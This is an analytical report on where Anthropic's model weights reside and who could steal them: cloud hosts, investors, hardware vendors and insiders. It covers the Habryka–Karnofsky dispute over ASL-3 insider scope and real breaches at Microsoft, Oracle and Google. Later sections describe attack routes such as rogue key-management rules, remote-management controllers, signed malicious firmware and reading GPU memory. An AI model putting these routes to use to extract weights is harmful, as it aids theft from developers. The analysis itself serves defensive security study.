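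Any host with suitable capacity could hold Anthropic's unreleased models and training snapshots, even if it sells no access to Claude. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how it divides capacity between training, research and serving customers. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

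Anthropic spreads this work over four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes software that Anthropic wrote to distribute work among them. The software makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier, but it may also be a shared weakness. An attacker who took control of software that can send jobs to several hosts might not need to break into each host. How much the attacker could do would depend on whether the software can also release the keys to the weights.

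### Sites where Anthropic leases the machines

Anthropic rents computing from cloud providers and has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will supply the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, according to UA.News's summary of the *Fortune* article *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic started signing purchase and lease agreements for the programme around 30 September 2026. Payments under the five-year lease total $125.2 billion before interest.

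Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. The programme could also improve security if Anthropic's own staff administer the machines, because fewer outsiders would have accounts on them. But outsiders would still work in the building. RAND's third security level requires the developer or a high-end security firm to guard the machines, and a contract for "data centre operations" could assign that task, and perhaps repairs, to somebody else.

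When a lease ends, the equipment goes back to its owner or on to another user, so somebody has to make sure that no storage device still holds a snapshot of the weights. Encryption helps if Anthropic controls the keys and destroys them.

### How many operators and copies

By the end of 2026, three to six outside operators probably hold Anthropic's weights. The low count includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the high count adds SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. Any Anthropic Direct site already in use would add to the total. The range for OpenAI is one to three, but it covers only the hosts revealed by its arrangement with Microsoft, so the true number could be higher.

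Google and SpaceX rent computing to Anthropic and also have their own AI businesses. They can run their own models on their own machines without giving a copy to an outside host. The number of hosts doesn't affect the risk of theft for models that Meta has published openly, because anyone can already download the weights.

The number of operators is a poor guide to the number of copies. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic's long-term commitments covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated computing capacity by early 2026. Suppose each set of serving machines holds one full copy of a model and draws 100 kilowatts, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. The whole capacity would then power 35,000 sets, and if 27 per cent of it served customers, those machines would hold more than 9,000 copies in memory.

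Much of that capacity does not exist yet, and the share used to serve customers will change. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, there would still be hundreds of copies of the weights. Nobody can guard that many individually, so their protection depends on how each operator sets up all its machines.

Contract totals also don't show how many regions or countries hold copies of the weights. One agreement may cover one site or twenty, and a cloud company may move work between its data centers without changing the price. Lists of the regions where a cloud offers a model would give a better lower limit on that number, though a request made in one region may run in another.

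### Contracts that are expensive to leave

Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft their minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity. If a developer finds a serious security weakness at a host, it can move its weights elsewhere but may have to keep paying for the unused machines. The minimum for Amazon averages $11 billion a year, close to Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Once SpaceX has delivered all its capacity, Anthropic will owe it about $3.1 billion a month. The contracts may let Anthropic leave early after a serious breach, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud agreements.

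Anthropic would also lose sales if it left one of its cloud hosts. Customers of the three large clouds can buy Claude through their existing accounts, and these sales made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. A security dispute with one of these hosts would therefore put both Anthropic's computing and its revenue at risk.

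Anthropic's spending commitments have grown quickly. According to Reuters, it had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable commitments for hosting and computing at the end of 2025, and more than $417 billion of total long-term commitments by early 2026. By the time of an amended prospectus on 2 November, purchases and leases came to about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These figures do not all measure the same thing, but they show that Anthropic chose most of its hosts for the next several years within a few months. Any security terms missing from those contracts will be harder to add later, because Anthropic has already committed to pay.

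Developers had strong reasons to sign these contracts. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand exceeds its available computing capacity, and a developer with such a shortage can't easily reject a host whose security is one level too low.

### Suppliers that also own shares

Many of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to a group of technology companies. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) names AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as buyers.

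| Company | What it supplies to Anthropic | Its investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Data centres, Trainium chips, sales of Claude | About $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion more on conditions; roughly 9 per cent of the company |
| Google | Computing, TPU chips, sales of Claude | Worth more than $100 billion at the listing price |
| Microsoft | Computing, sales of Claude | Took part in the November 2026 sale |
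| Nvidia and AMD | Chips in the machines that Anthropic uses | Took part in the November 2026 sale |
| Broadcom | Infrastructure, with potential financing of $42 billion | Took part in the November 2026 sale |

Anthropic has limited these shareholders' voting power. Its prospectus creates a non-voting class of shares, Class N, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". According to thezvi, Amazon and Google receive Class N shares. The seven co-founders together control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

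These rules address part of RAND's concern that an investor could use its stake to force a developer into giving access. They don't address the pressure a partner can apply as a supplier. A host that controls scarce computing capacity has influence over Anthropic even if it owns no shares, and an investor that has promised more money on certain conditions has influence even without a vote. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing capacity.

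The prospectus is more specific about what the large cloud providers can see. Anthropic warns that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favor their own AI models over Claude. It adds that its ties to them have drawn antitrust scrutiny and could draw more. A rival could use this business information to compete without learning how Claude works. But companies write the risk section of a prospectus to warn investors about possible losses, so it is a poor guide to what else a host can access.

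OpenAI's partners have similarly overlapping roles. Microsoft is OpenAI's host, licensee and competitor, and held about 27 per cent of the company after the October 2025 agreement. Nvidia is an investor in OpenAI too, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. A chip maker with shares in two competing developers has commercial reasons to learn about both. Any route it has to the weights would be through its hardware and hardware updates.

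### What investors learn

Investors can obtain non-public information through due diligence, in which they examine a company's accounts, contracts and legal risks before investing. They may also have information rights, which are contractual rights to receive non-public information after investing, normally accounts, budgets and plans. Some may also send a non-voting observer to board meetings. None of these normally requires access to the systems that hold weights, but an observer who hears directors discuss an unreleased model may still learn something useful about the developer's methods.

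Anthropic's listing has made some of this information public. Anyone can now read about its revenue, its main suppliers and the chips it uses, so private information rights reveal less than they did. An attacker also no longer needs an informant to find out which companies run Claude's machines and how long their contracts last.

RAND recommends vetting investors at its fourth security level, and a stock market listing also makes that harder. Anthropic could examine the companies that bought shares privately, but it does not choose who buys shares on the exchange. A hostile state that bought shares there would gain little, because those buyers get only public information and the founders' voting majority prevents them from taking control.

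A large private stake with negotiated rights would be more useful to a state. Asianet Newsable's December 2025 list of OpenAI's investors includes MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The list does not show what information MGX receives, and MGX's inclusion is not evidence that it has access to weights. A developer with a state-backed investor would need to know who at the fund receives its briefings and whether they may pass them on to the government.

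Anthropic's warnings about espionage focus more on people than on shareholdings. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that states or insiders could gain unauthorised access to information about its models. It gave the example of someone taking a job at Anthropic under a false identity, and said outsiders could pressure its employees to share sensitive data. Companies commonly list many risks before a share sale, so the warning does not mean either has happened.

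### Government customers and disconnected sites

The October 2025 agreement allowed OpenAI to offer API access to US national security customers on any cloud. API access does not give the customer the weights. But if the customer's network has no outside connection, the model has to run inside that network, and someone must first bring in a copy of the weights.

The operator of that network then holds the weights, whether it is a cloud company working for the government or the government itself. Isolation makes remote theft much harder, because an attacker cannot reach the machines over the internet. It also leaves the developer relying on the operator to report what happens there. The developer cannot monitor the logs from its own offices or check whether an administrator has made another copy, and it may lack the security clearance to visit.

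A developer can avoid this risk by supplying a model whose weights it is willing to publish. The October agreement also allowed OpenAI to release the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria. A customer can run such a model on an isolated network without holding secret weights, but it would have to do without any private OpenAI model that is more capable.

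## Whether a cloud host could take or lose the weights

A cloud host could copy a developer's weights for itself, or an intruder could break into the host and copy them. Neither is publicly known to have happened to a frontier model. The fullest public argument about theft by a host was in November 2025, between Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, and two people at Anthropic. The evidence on theft from a host comes from inquiries, company disclosures and a criminal trial about hosts that lost something other than weights.

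### Habryka's argument

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Claude Opus 4 was released, included AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections for models that could, for instance, help people make biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released with these protections, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Under ASL-3, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

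Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic had probably broken this commitment. His argument runs as follows:

1. A developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that run its machines.
2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Staff could alter the access logs, for example, or send a newly requested server's traffic to a different machine.
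4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights from a serving machine without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic named "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers it would protect against, and it made no exception for teams at its own hosts.

The second step is well supported. Habryka inferred it from the many cloud regions that offer Claude, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds among the services for its two strongest models at the time, both under ASL-3. Habryka also thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in the hosts' data centers or access logs that the host could not falsify. Even with cameras, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that they pointed at the right machines.

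The first step is true only if the host can read what its machines compute. Hardware that kept the operator out would protect the weights better than the host's own staff and procedures do, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Habryka's main evidence for that step is an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, which sets out what would protect a model from physical tampering. Most of those measures are not standard in data centres, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts had not yet adopted them. This evidence is indirect, and the public does not know how Anthropic's serving machines are set up, though researchers have broken some kinds of protected memory in laboratories.

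Habryka also guessed, more tentatively, that many attackers without state-level skills could now reach Claude's weights through Microsoft, which had announced that day that it would host the model. He understood Microsoft's data-centre security to be substantially worse than Amazon's or Google's. He said he was "really not confident of this" and gave no evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation.

### Whether a host would try

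Habryka estimated about a 6 per cent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would, within the following year, think it worth the risk to try to steal the weights, and about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them had a team capable of it. Both figures are one person's guesses, and the first doesn't account for the chance that an attempt would fail. That year is now roughly over with no public sign of an attempt, which is consistent with his estimate, but also with a much lower one or with a theft that nobody noticed.

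The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that Microsoft would lose far more from getting caught than it could gain. Habryka replied with an example in which 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, theft makes having it 10 per cent more likely, and the chance of getting caught is below 10 per cent. If "10 per cent more likely" means 10 percentage points, the expected gain is 3 per cent of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10). By this calculation, at a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the theft is worth more than it risks if discovery would cost the company less than 30 per cent of its value.

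Hodak answered that executives would not even make this calculation, because the theft would almost certainly be a felony and could send them to prison. The objection is strong because the executives would be risking prison for a gain that went mostly to shareholders. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers committed fraud over diesel emissions for what he considered a smaller gain. Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic, so a scandal that damaged Anthropic would reduce the value of their own investments. But Google and Microsoft build competing models and could use what they stole.

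A foreign intelligence service could also recruit a few of a host's employees to steal the weights without any executive knowing. This may be more realistic than a theft ordered by the company, but it falls outside the promise that Habryka was testing, because Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. When Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's support, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 policy update addressed the concern. Habryka said Clinton also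 made a few comments off the record.

Clinton's assurance is important because he had access to information that Habryka lacked. But applying the same controls everywhere does not show that they would stop the owner of the building, and Clinton's later answer cited the limits of the policy rather than a defence.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied that he considered the threat out of scope because the May 2025 update excluded "sophisticated insiders" from ASL-3. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. He also said that Anthropic employees would outnumber the outsiders covered by the exclusion, and that he did not think thousands of people at partners had authorised access to weights.

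Karnofsky also argued that theft by a large American company would add little to the danger that ASL-3 addresses. At that level of capability, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups. Security that stops most opportunistic thieves would keep the weights from these people, and a host that stole a model to improve its own products would have no obvious reason to pass it on. This is a reasonable defence of the policy's priorities, but it doesn't settle Habryka's main complaint, that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver. Habryka considered Anthropic's security commitments too ambitious and did not call the arrangement reckless.

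### Who counts as an insider

Version 2.2 defined a sophisticated insider as one with lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or with the ability to request temporary access. It did not define "insider". The exchange produced three readings, which put a host's staff in different places:

| Who is an insider | A host's technician who can reach the machines but has no permission to use the weights | Consequence |
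|---|---|---|
| Only people who work for Anthropic (Habryka) | An outside attacker, within scope | Anthropic must be able to stop an espionage team at a host |
| Anyone with access to the systems, whoever employs them | A sophisticated insider, out of scope | ASL-3 offers no promise against a large part of the host's staff |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's later explanation) | An attacker within scope | ASL-3 excludes only the few partner staff who have permission |

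Habryka guessed that the second reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, though he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. He later narrowed his concern to hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, who had both the opportunity and a motive. He did not explain how he reached any of these numbers.

Both sides can find support elsewhere. Karnofsky cited a definition of "insider" from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which he thought allowed for people outside the organisation. Another participant searched RAND's report on weights and found one phrase that gave company employees only as an example of insiders, though almost every other passage on insiders mentioned employees alone. Habryka said he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some security background, and none of those outside Anthropic found the broader reading natural. He was 75 per cent confident that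 a neutral judge would agree with him.

Anthropic's explanation of the May 2025 change favours Habryka's reading. The company argued that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be able to steal a model, so excluding them would hardly affect the risk. If the exclusion also covers the staff of several cloud companies, the number may no longer be small. A commenter in the discussion pointed out that criminals often break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access, so a broad exclusion also weakens the promise to stop criminals.

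A second exclusion in version 2.2 might cover a host. It applied to about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop attacks on previously unknown flaws. Habryka thought this did not apply to hosts, because people already inside the building would not need such an attack. He also thought that if Amazon and Google counted, far more than ten organisations would have to count.

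Karnofsky eventually said he had meant people with authorised access and did not know why the policy referred to access to systems. On that reading, an executive who sends a team into a data centre without Anthropic's permission is within the policy's scope after all. He thought Anthropic was highly protected against such partner staff, but said he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls. The two men were then disagreeing about a technical fact, and neither had published evidence that could settle it.

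### What Amazon's Nitro design prevents

Another commenter replied to Habryka that standing next to a server is not the same as having access to its data. The commenter's example was Nitro, the hardware and software under Amazon's cloud servers, which moves networking, storage and management from the main processor to separate cards. Amazon's staff cannot log in to the machine that runs a customer's work, and there is no master account for maintenance. Administrators can send only a fixed set of commands, none of which gives access to the customer's memory. According to the commenter, Amazon built these limits into the hardware, so a manager cannot waive them.

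The commenter also cited a 2023 review that Amazon commissioned from NCC Group, a British security company, which reported "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". NCC Group reviewed the architecture, and its original sentence begins with the qualification "As a matter of design". The questions it assessed included whether employees could log in to the underlying host, whether administrative commands could reach customer content, and whether the machines would run only tested and signed software. The security claims do not cover someone opening a running server and attaching equipment to it, and they do not specifically cover AI accelerators, whose memory holds the weights during inference.

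Nitro should still prevent a dishonest or blackmailed technician who has only the normal administrative tools from taking the weights. RAND's experts considered bribery one of the more feasible attacks for a criminal group, and a design with no operator log-in removes much of the access a bribe would buy. Habryka accepted that nobody can simply walk up to a machine and take the data, but he maintained that a "mildly sophisticated" team with unlimited access to the hardware could still get the weights from a typical rack.

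Nitro machines run software that Amazon has signed, which stops an individual employee from installing something else. But Amazon writes and signs that software, so the company could in principle deliberately sign a version that copies memory. The obstacle would then be keeping the plot secret, since many engineers would probably have to take part or look away. A developer could reduce this risk if it could check exactly which software each machine was running before releasing the key to the weights.

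The commenter presented Amazon as an example of any competently run cloud company. NCC Group's findings apply only to Amazon, though it is reasonable to expect similar results for Google and Microsoft, which have both invested heavily in isolating customers from operators. Anthropic's newer hosts, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, would each need a separate review.

### What Anthropic commits to in 2026

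Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, three months after the dispute, and published its first risk report under the new version. The report says Anthropic protects ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, including "corporate espionage actors". It again excludes sophisticated insiders from this claim and defines them by access to systems that process weights, the wording that Karnofsky could not explain. Anthropic says that protecting against these insiders and the strongest state attackers would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

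The report lists ten notable security controls. The last column here is a judgement about how far they would hinder a host:

| Control | Main purpose | Effect on a host's own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | To make copying over the network slow and visible | Little against someone who copies memory to a drive |
| A second employee's approval for access to weights | To stop one rogue or hacked employee | None if the host goes around Anthropic's approval system |
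| Approved software and approved devices only | To keep malware and unknown computers out | None at the server itself |
| Rules on where cloud storage may hold weights | To prevent stray copies | The host's own software enforces them |
| Hourly log-in for powerful cloud accounts; location checks | To make stolen credentials less useful | Probably depend on the host's log-in systems |
| Central logs with automatic alerts | To detect unusual activity | Work only for events that the logs record |

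Most of these controls protect Anthropic's account at the host from third parties, and several work only if the host is honest and its log-in system is secure. Anthropic may have other measures to protect against hosts. It lists physical attacks and cloud infrastructure compromise among the six kinds of attack it considered, and it redacted, for safety reasons, part of the discussion of access to weights.

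Anthropic's earlier plans were similar. Its web page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) still lists the ASL-3 measures it planned in October 2024, including fake model weights that raise an alarm when someone accesses them and regular audits of its cloud environments for configuration mistakes. The fake weights might catch a host's employee who searches through storage, but they would not catch a team that reads the memory of a machine already known to be serving Claude.

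Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It makes one senior official responsible for checking major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. But it does not define "insider" or set a separate rule for hosts, so it lacks the clarification Karnofsky said he would argue for. One passage refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", which suggests that some insiders are not employees.

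The stricter parts of version 3.4 are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which RAND suspected standard cloud services could not reach. In the same passage, Anthropic says that companies bound by a credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google joined such a regime as a developer, Anthropic could then stop treating it as a potential thief, even though Google would still run Anthropic's models on its own machines.

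Theft from a host could also do more damage than before. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest report, the publicly available model Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation because of its skill at cyberattacks. Fable 5's classifiers block more customer requests, but they would not stop someone from copying the weights off a serving machine, so anyone who stole Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

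ai.rud.is also notes that some of Anthropic's monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. The company discloses such gaps itself, which makes its reports more credible, but outsiders learn of them only when it chooses to publish. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August report as a correction of the one before it. Anthropic's statements about its hosts come from the same process of self-reporting and could also need correcting.

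### OpenAI's and Google's commitments

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" level of capability. The listed controls include access management, supply chain security and independent audits. OpenAI describes them in general terms and, unlike Anthropic, does not say which kinds of attacker they should stop. This makes its commitment less informative but also harder to violate. A critic could not easily repeat Habryka's argument about cloud hosts against OpenAI, because OpenAI made no specific promise about espionage teams.

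Google DeepMind ties its commitments to RAND's scale. The 2025 editions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend security ranging from about SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities to SL4 for AI that could fully automate AI research. Because SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, any developer that adopted its definition in full would have to address cloud hosts' access. This matters less for Google, which runs its own data centres. The technicians there are Google employees, so they are insiders under every reading in the Anthropic dispute.

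### Intrusions into Microsoft

Outsiders have studied Microsoft's security failures more closely than those of any other host. In May and June 2023, attackers whom the US government linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They copied about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts that examined major incidents, reported on the case in April 2024.

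The attackers had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft used to prove that a user had logged in, and could use it to forge that proof. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it, but had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021 after an outage. A separate flaw let the forged log-ins work on business and government accounts too. The State Department noticed the intrusion in its own logs. Microsoft could not establish how the attackers had obtained the key.

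The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, which gives some support to Habryka's remark about the differences between hosts. But the case concerned email, and the board did not find that the key opened the kind of servers that run AI models. The case is relevant to weights because it shows that a host's log-in system is a shared point of failure. Short sessions and location checks give much less protection if an attacker can forge the host's approval.

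Microsoft has since moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware that replaces them automatically, and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Those changes address the specific failure, but there is now less outside scrutiny of the rest of Microsoft's security because the US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

A second intrusion began in November 2023 and became public in January 2024. A Russian intelligence group guessed the password of an old test account that lacked a second log-in step, then used the account to reach Microsoft's corporate email, including that of senior managers and security staff. In March 2024, Microsoft said that the group had used information from the emails to get into some of its source code and internal systems. Microsoft later removed millions of unused customer environments like the one the attackers had entered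 through. The group got in without first attacking the well-guarded part of the company, and a similar forgotten account could give attackers a way into a host that also stores weights.

In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China helped maintain Microsoft cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands for them, but often lacked the expertise to recognise a harmful one. ProPublica did not report that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack. Within days, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work, and Congress later passed a ban on such access to the department's cloud systems.

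This case is most relevant to who counts as an insider. The engineers were not authorised to access the data, but they could decide what commands ran on the machines that held it. Under Karnofsky's later reading, such people would not be insiders, so Anthropic would have to be able to stop them. It would first have to know that they exist, and even the Defense Department appears not to have understood how its own cloud host did this work.

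### Cases at other hosts

In March 2025, a hacker offered for sale what he said were six million records from Oracle's cloud log-in systems. Oracle, which supplies computing to OpenAI, denied any breach of its main cloud service. It later told customers that someone had taken user names from two obsolete servers, which it said had never been part of that service. Security researchers disputed how accurate the denial was. A developer relies on its host to report incidents promptly and fully, but Oracle's customers had to work out what had happened from the hacker's samples and Oracle's narrow statements.

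The clearest insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Between 2022 and 2023, he copied hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that manages its AI data centres, while working with technology companies in China. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not notice for many months.

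The Ding case shows that a host with a strong security reputation can employ someone who steals for a foreign competitor. It isn't evidence that he could have copied terabytes of weights, because he took know-how, which fits easily into documents. The files he took described the systems Google uses to run its own and its customers' models, which could help an attacker look for a way in.

### Why weights may be safer with a host

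A developer that avoided cloud companies would have to guard buildings, maintain servers and detect intruders itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have done this for many years, with larger security teams than an AI company could easily hire. For this reason, RAND accepted an ordinary cloud provider at its two lowest security levels. Banks and governments also use these hosts, so when another customer finds a flaw, the repair protects the developer too.

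The US government trusts some cloud hosts with secrets. According to Anthropic, a version of Claude for national security users runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a clearance and Anthropic does not currently monitor how people use the model. Amazon can evidently build a service that meets strict rules against insider threats. But the ordinary data centres that serve most Claude customers do not have to meet those rules, so this is better evidence of what a host could do than of what it does for Anthropic.

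Many cloud breaches begin with a customer's mistake. In 2019, a former Amazon employee took data on about 100 million Americans that the bank Capital One kept on Amazon's cloud. She exploited a firewall that the bank had configured badly. Amazon's underlying systems worked as designed, and her earlier job there had given her no special access. A developer that ran its own servers could make the same mistake and would also have to secure the underlying systems itself.

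These arguments are strongest when the attackers are criminals or less skilled state groups, which have to get past the host's defences from outside. A developer at about SL3 probably gains protection against them by using one of the three large hosts, though a smaller or newer host may not offer the same benefit. The host's size and skill don't protect the developer against the host itself, or against a state with people inside the host. Only hardware whose owner can't extract the secrets it holds would help in those cases.

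## What laboratory attacks on chips and servers show

Intel, AMD and Nvidia build confidential computing into their newer chips. A developer that uses it relies less on its host and more on the hardware makers. In 2025, university researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's versions with equipment that cost less than $1,000. There is no publicly known case of anyone stealing frontier weights this way.

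### The companies that make and maintain the machines

An AI server contains parts from many companies. Nvidia (2026) says its newest platform, Vera Rubin, has hundreds of supply chain partners, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries. StorageReview (2026) names twelve companies that it expects to build servers with Vera Rubin products, including Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn.

Few of these companies receive model weights, but they could alter or open a machine that holds them. The table describes what each kind of vendor could normally do, whether by choice or because an attacker had broken into the vendor's systems.

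| Vendor | Before delivery | After delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Designers of accelerators and processors | Change the chip's design, its built-in keys and its first firmware | Send signed firmware and driver updates |
| Server assemblers | Change boards, memory and installed firmware | Send updates; handle returned and repaired parts |
| Makers of firmware and remote-management controllers | Change the code that starts the server and controls it from a distance | Send updates to that code |
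| Makers of network equipment | Change switches, network cards and their firmware | Send updates; a flaw could expose any unencrypted traffic |
| Maintenance firms | Usually nothing | Open the machine, reach its memory slots and take away old parts |

The remote-management controller is a small second computer on the server's main board, with its own memory and network connection. Technicians use it to restart the server, update its firmware or see its screen without entering the building. In the Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) warn that the effects can be "catastrophic" if the wrong person gets this access. When Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), its main accelerators, run in confidential mode, they block the controller's routes to customer data and give it only anonymous readings of the card's health. They also switch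 off a debugging port that engineers use to inspect electronic parts.

Some network equipment now has similar power over a server. Hosts can use Nvidia's BlueField-4, a separate processor for networking, storage and security, to isolate customers from one another. But whoever controls that processor also controls part of what the server sends and receives.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic that Habryka cited against Anthropic, describes how a developer could serve a model from an enclave.

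The process has six steps, and each of them still requires the developer to trust somebody:

1. **Root of trust.** During manufacture, the chip maker fuses a private signing key into the chip, where software cannot read it. The developer has to trust the maker and its factories not to have kept a copy or built in a hidden way around the protection.
2. **Measurement.** When the machine starts, the chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed. The hardware also computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The developer relies on the maker to guard its signing keys and on the hardware to measure correctly.
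3. **Attestation.** The processor and the accelerator each sign a report of what they are and how they are configured, and a verifier compares the reports with approved values. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a verification service that Nvidia runs itself. A developer that uses it trusts Nvidia both to make the chip and to check it.
4. **Release of the key.** The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate key management system holds the key. If the attestation is valid, this system sends the key in a form that only the attested enclave can open. The developer has to trust whoever can change the key system's rules.
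5. **Decryption.** Software inside the enclave decrypts the weights. In Nvidia's common arrangement, this happens in the main processor's protected memory, and the processor encrypts the weights again before sending them to the GPU. The developer has to trust the processor's maker and whoever wrote and built the software.
6. **Computation.** The GPU decrypts the weights into its own memory and runs the model. The developer relies on the GPU's access controls and on the people who can physically reach the machine.

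Anyone who gets past the access controls on GPU memory can read the weights stored there. Nvidia's chips restrict which programs can read that memory but do not encrypt it, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing theft of deployed models. Encrypting it would slow the GPU down too much.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the rest of the server and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. A dishonest host fits this description, and it can still get the weights if it also runs the key system. Cloud companies' own key services are the most convenient choice, but a host could bypass the rules in its own service and decrypt the weights. An attacker who took over the developer's administrator account at the host could do the same by changing the rules.

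A developer can instead keep the keys on its own machine, but it then has to build a secure key system and check attestations correctly without the host's help. It can also run the key system inside the enclave, so the key never leaves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is difficult in some current enclaves, which have no permanent storage for a key.

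The software in the enclave could also leak the weights, since it has to decrypt them. If the host builds that software, the developer cannot be sure the host has added nothing to it. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which both companies compile the same source code and check that the results are identical. Developers also have to withdraw old versions' permission to request the key. Otherwise an attacker could use an old version with a known flaw to reach the weights.

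### Who stays trusted in Nvidia's systems

Nvidia's documentation describes several arrangements. In one, the developer runs its software in a protected virtual machine that the host's software should not be able to access. In another, meant for AI labs that operate whole dedicated servers, the developer also controls the server's operating system. This removes the dependence on the host's software, but the developer's own administrators could still reach the data. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential-computing services, reports that Nvidia announced this kind of support for its existing Grace Blackwell systems only on 21 October 2026, and that customers must build and secure the whole software stack themselves.

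Frontier models are too large for one GPU, so their data also needs protection as it moves between GPUs. Nvidia's Hopper generation doesn't encrypt this traffic, and Nvidia relies on giving all eight GPUs in a server to the same customer. That keeps other customers out but doesn't protect against someone who taps the connections. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts the traffic. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that in servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, the host still runs the software that manages the switches between the GPUs. The customer can check the GPUs' state and some signs of the connections' health. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Vera Rubin extends protection across a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

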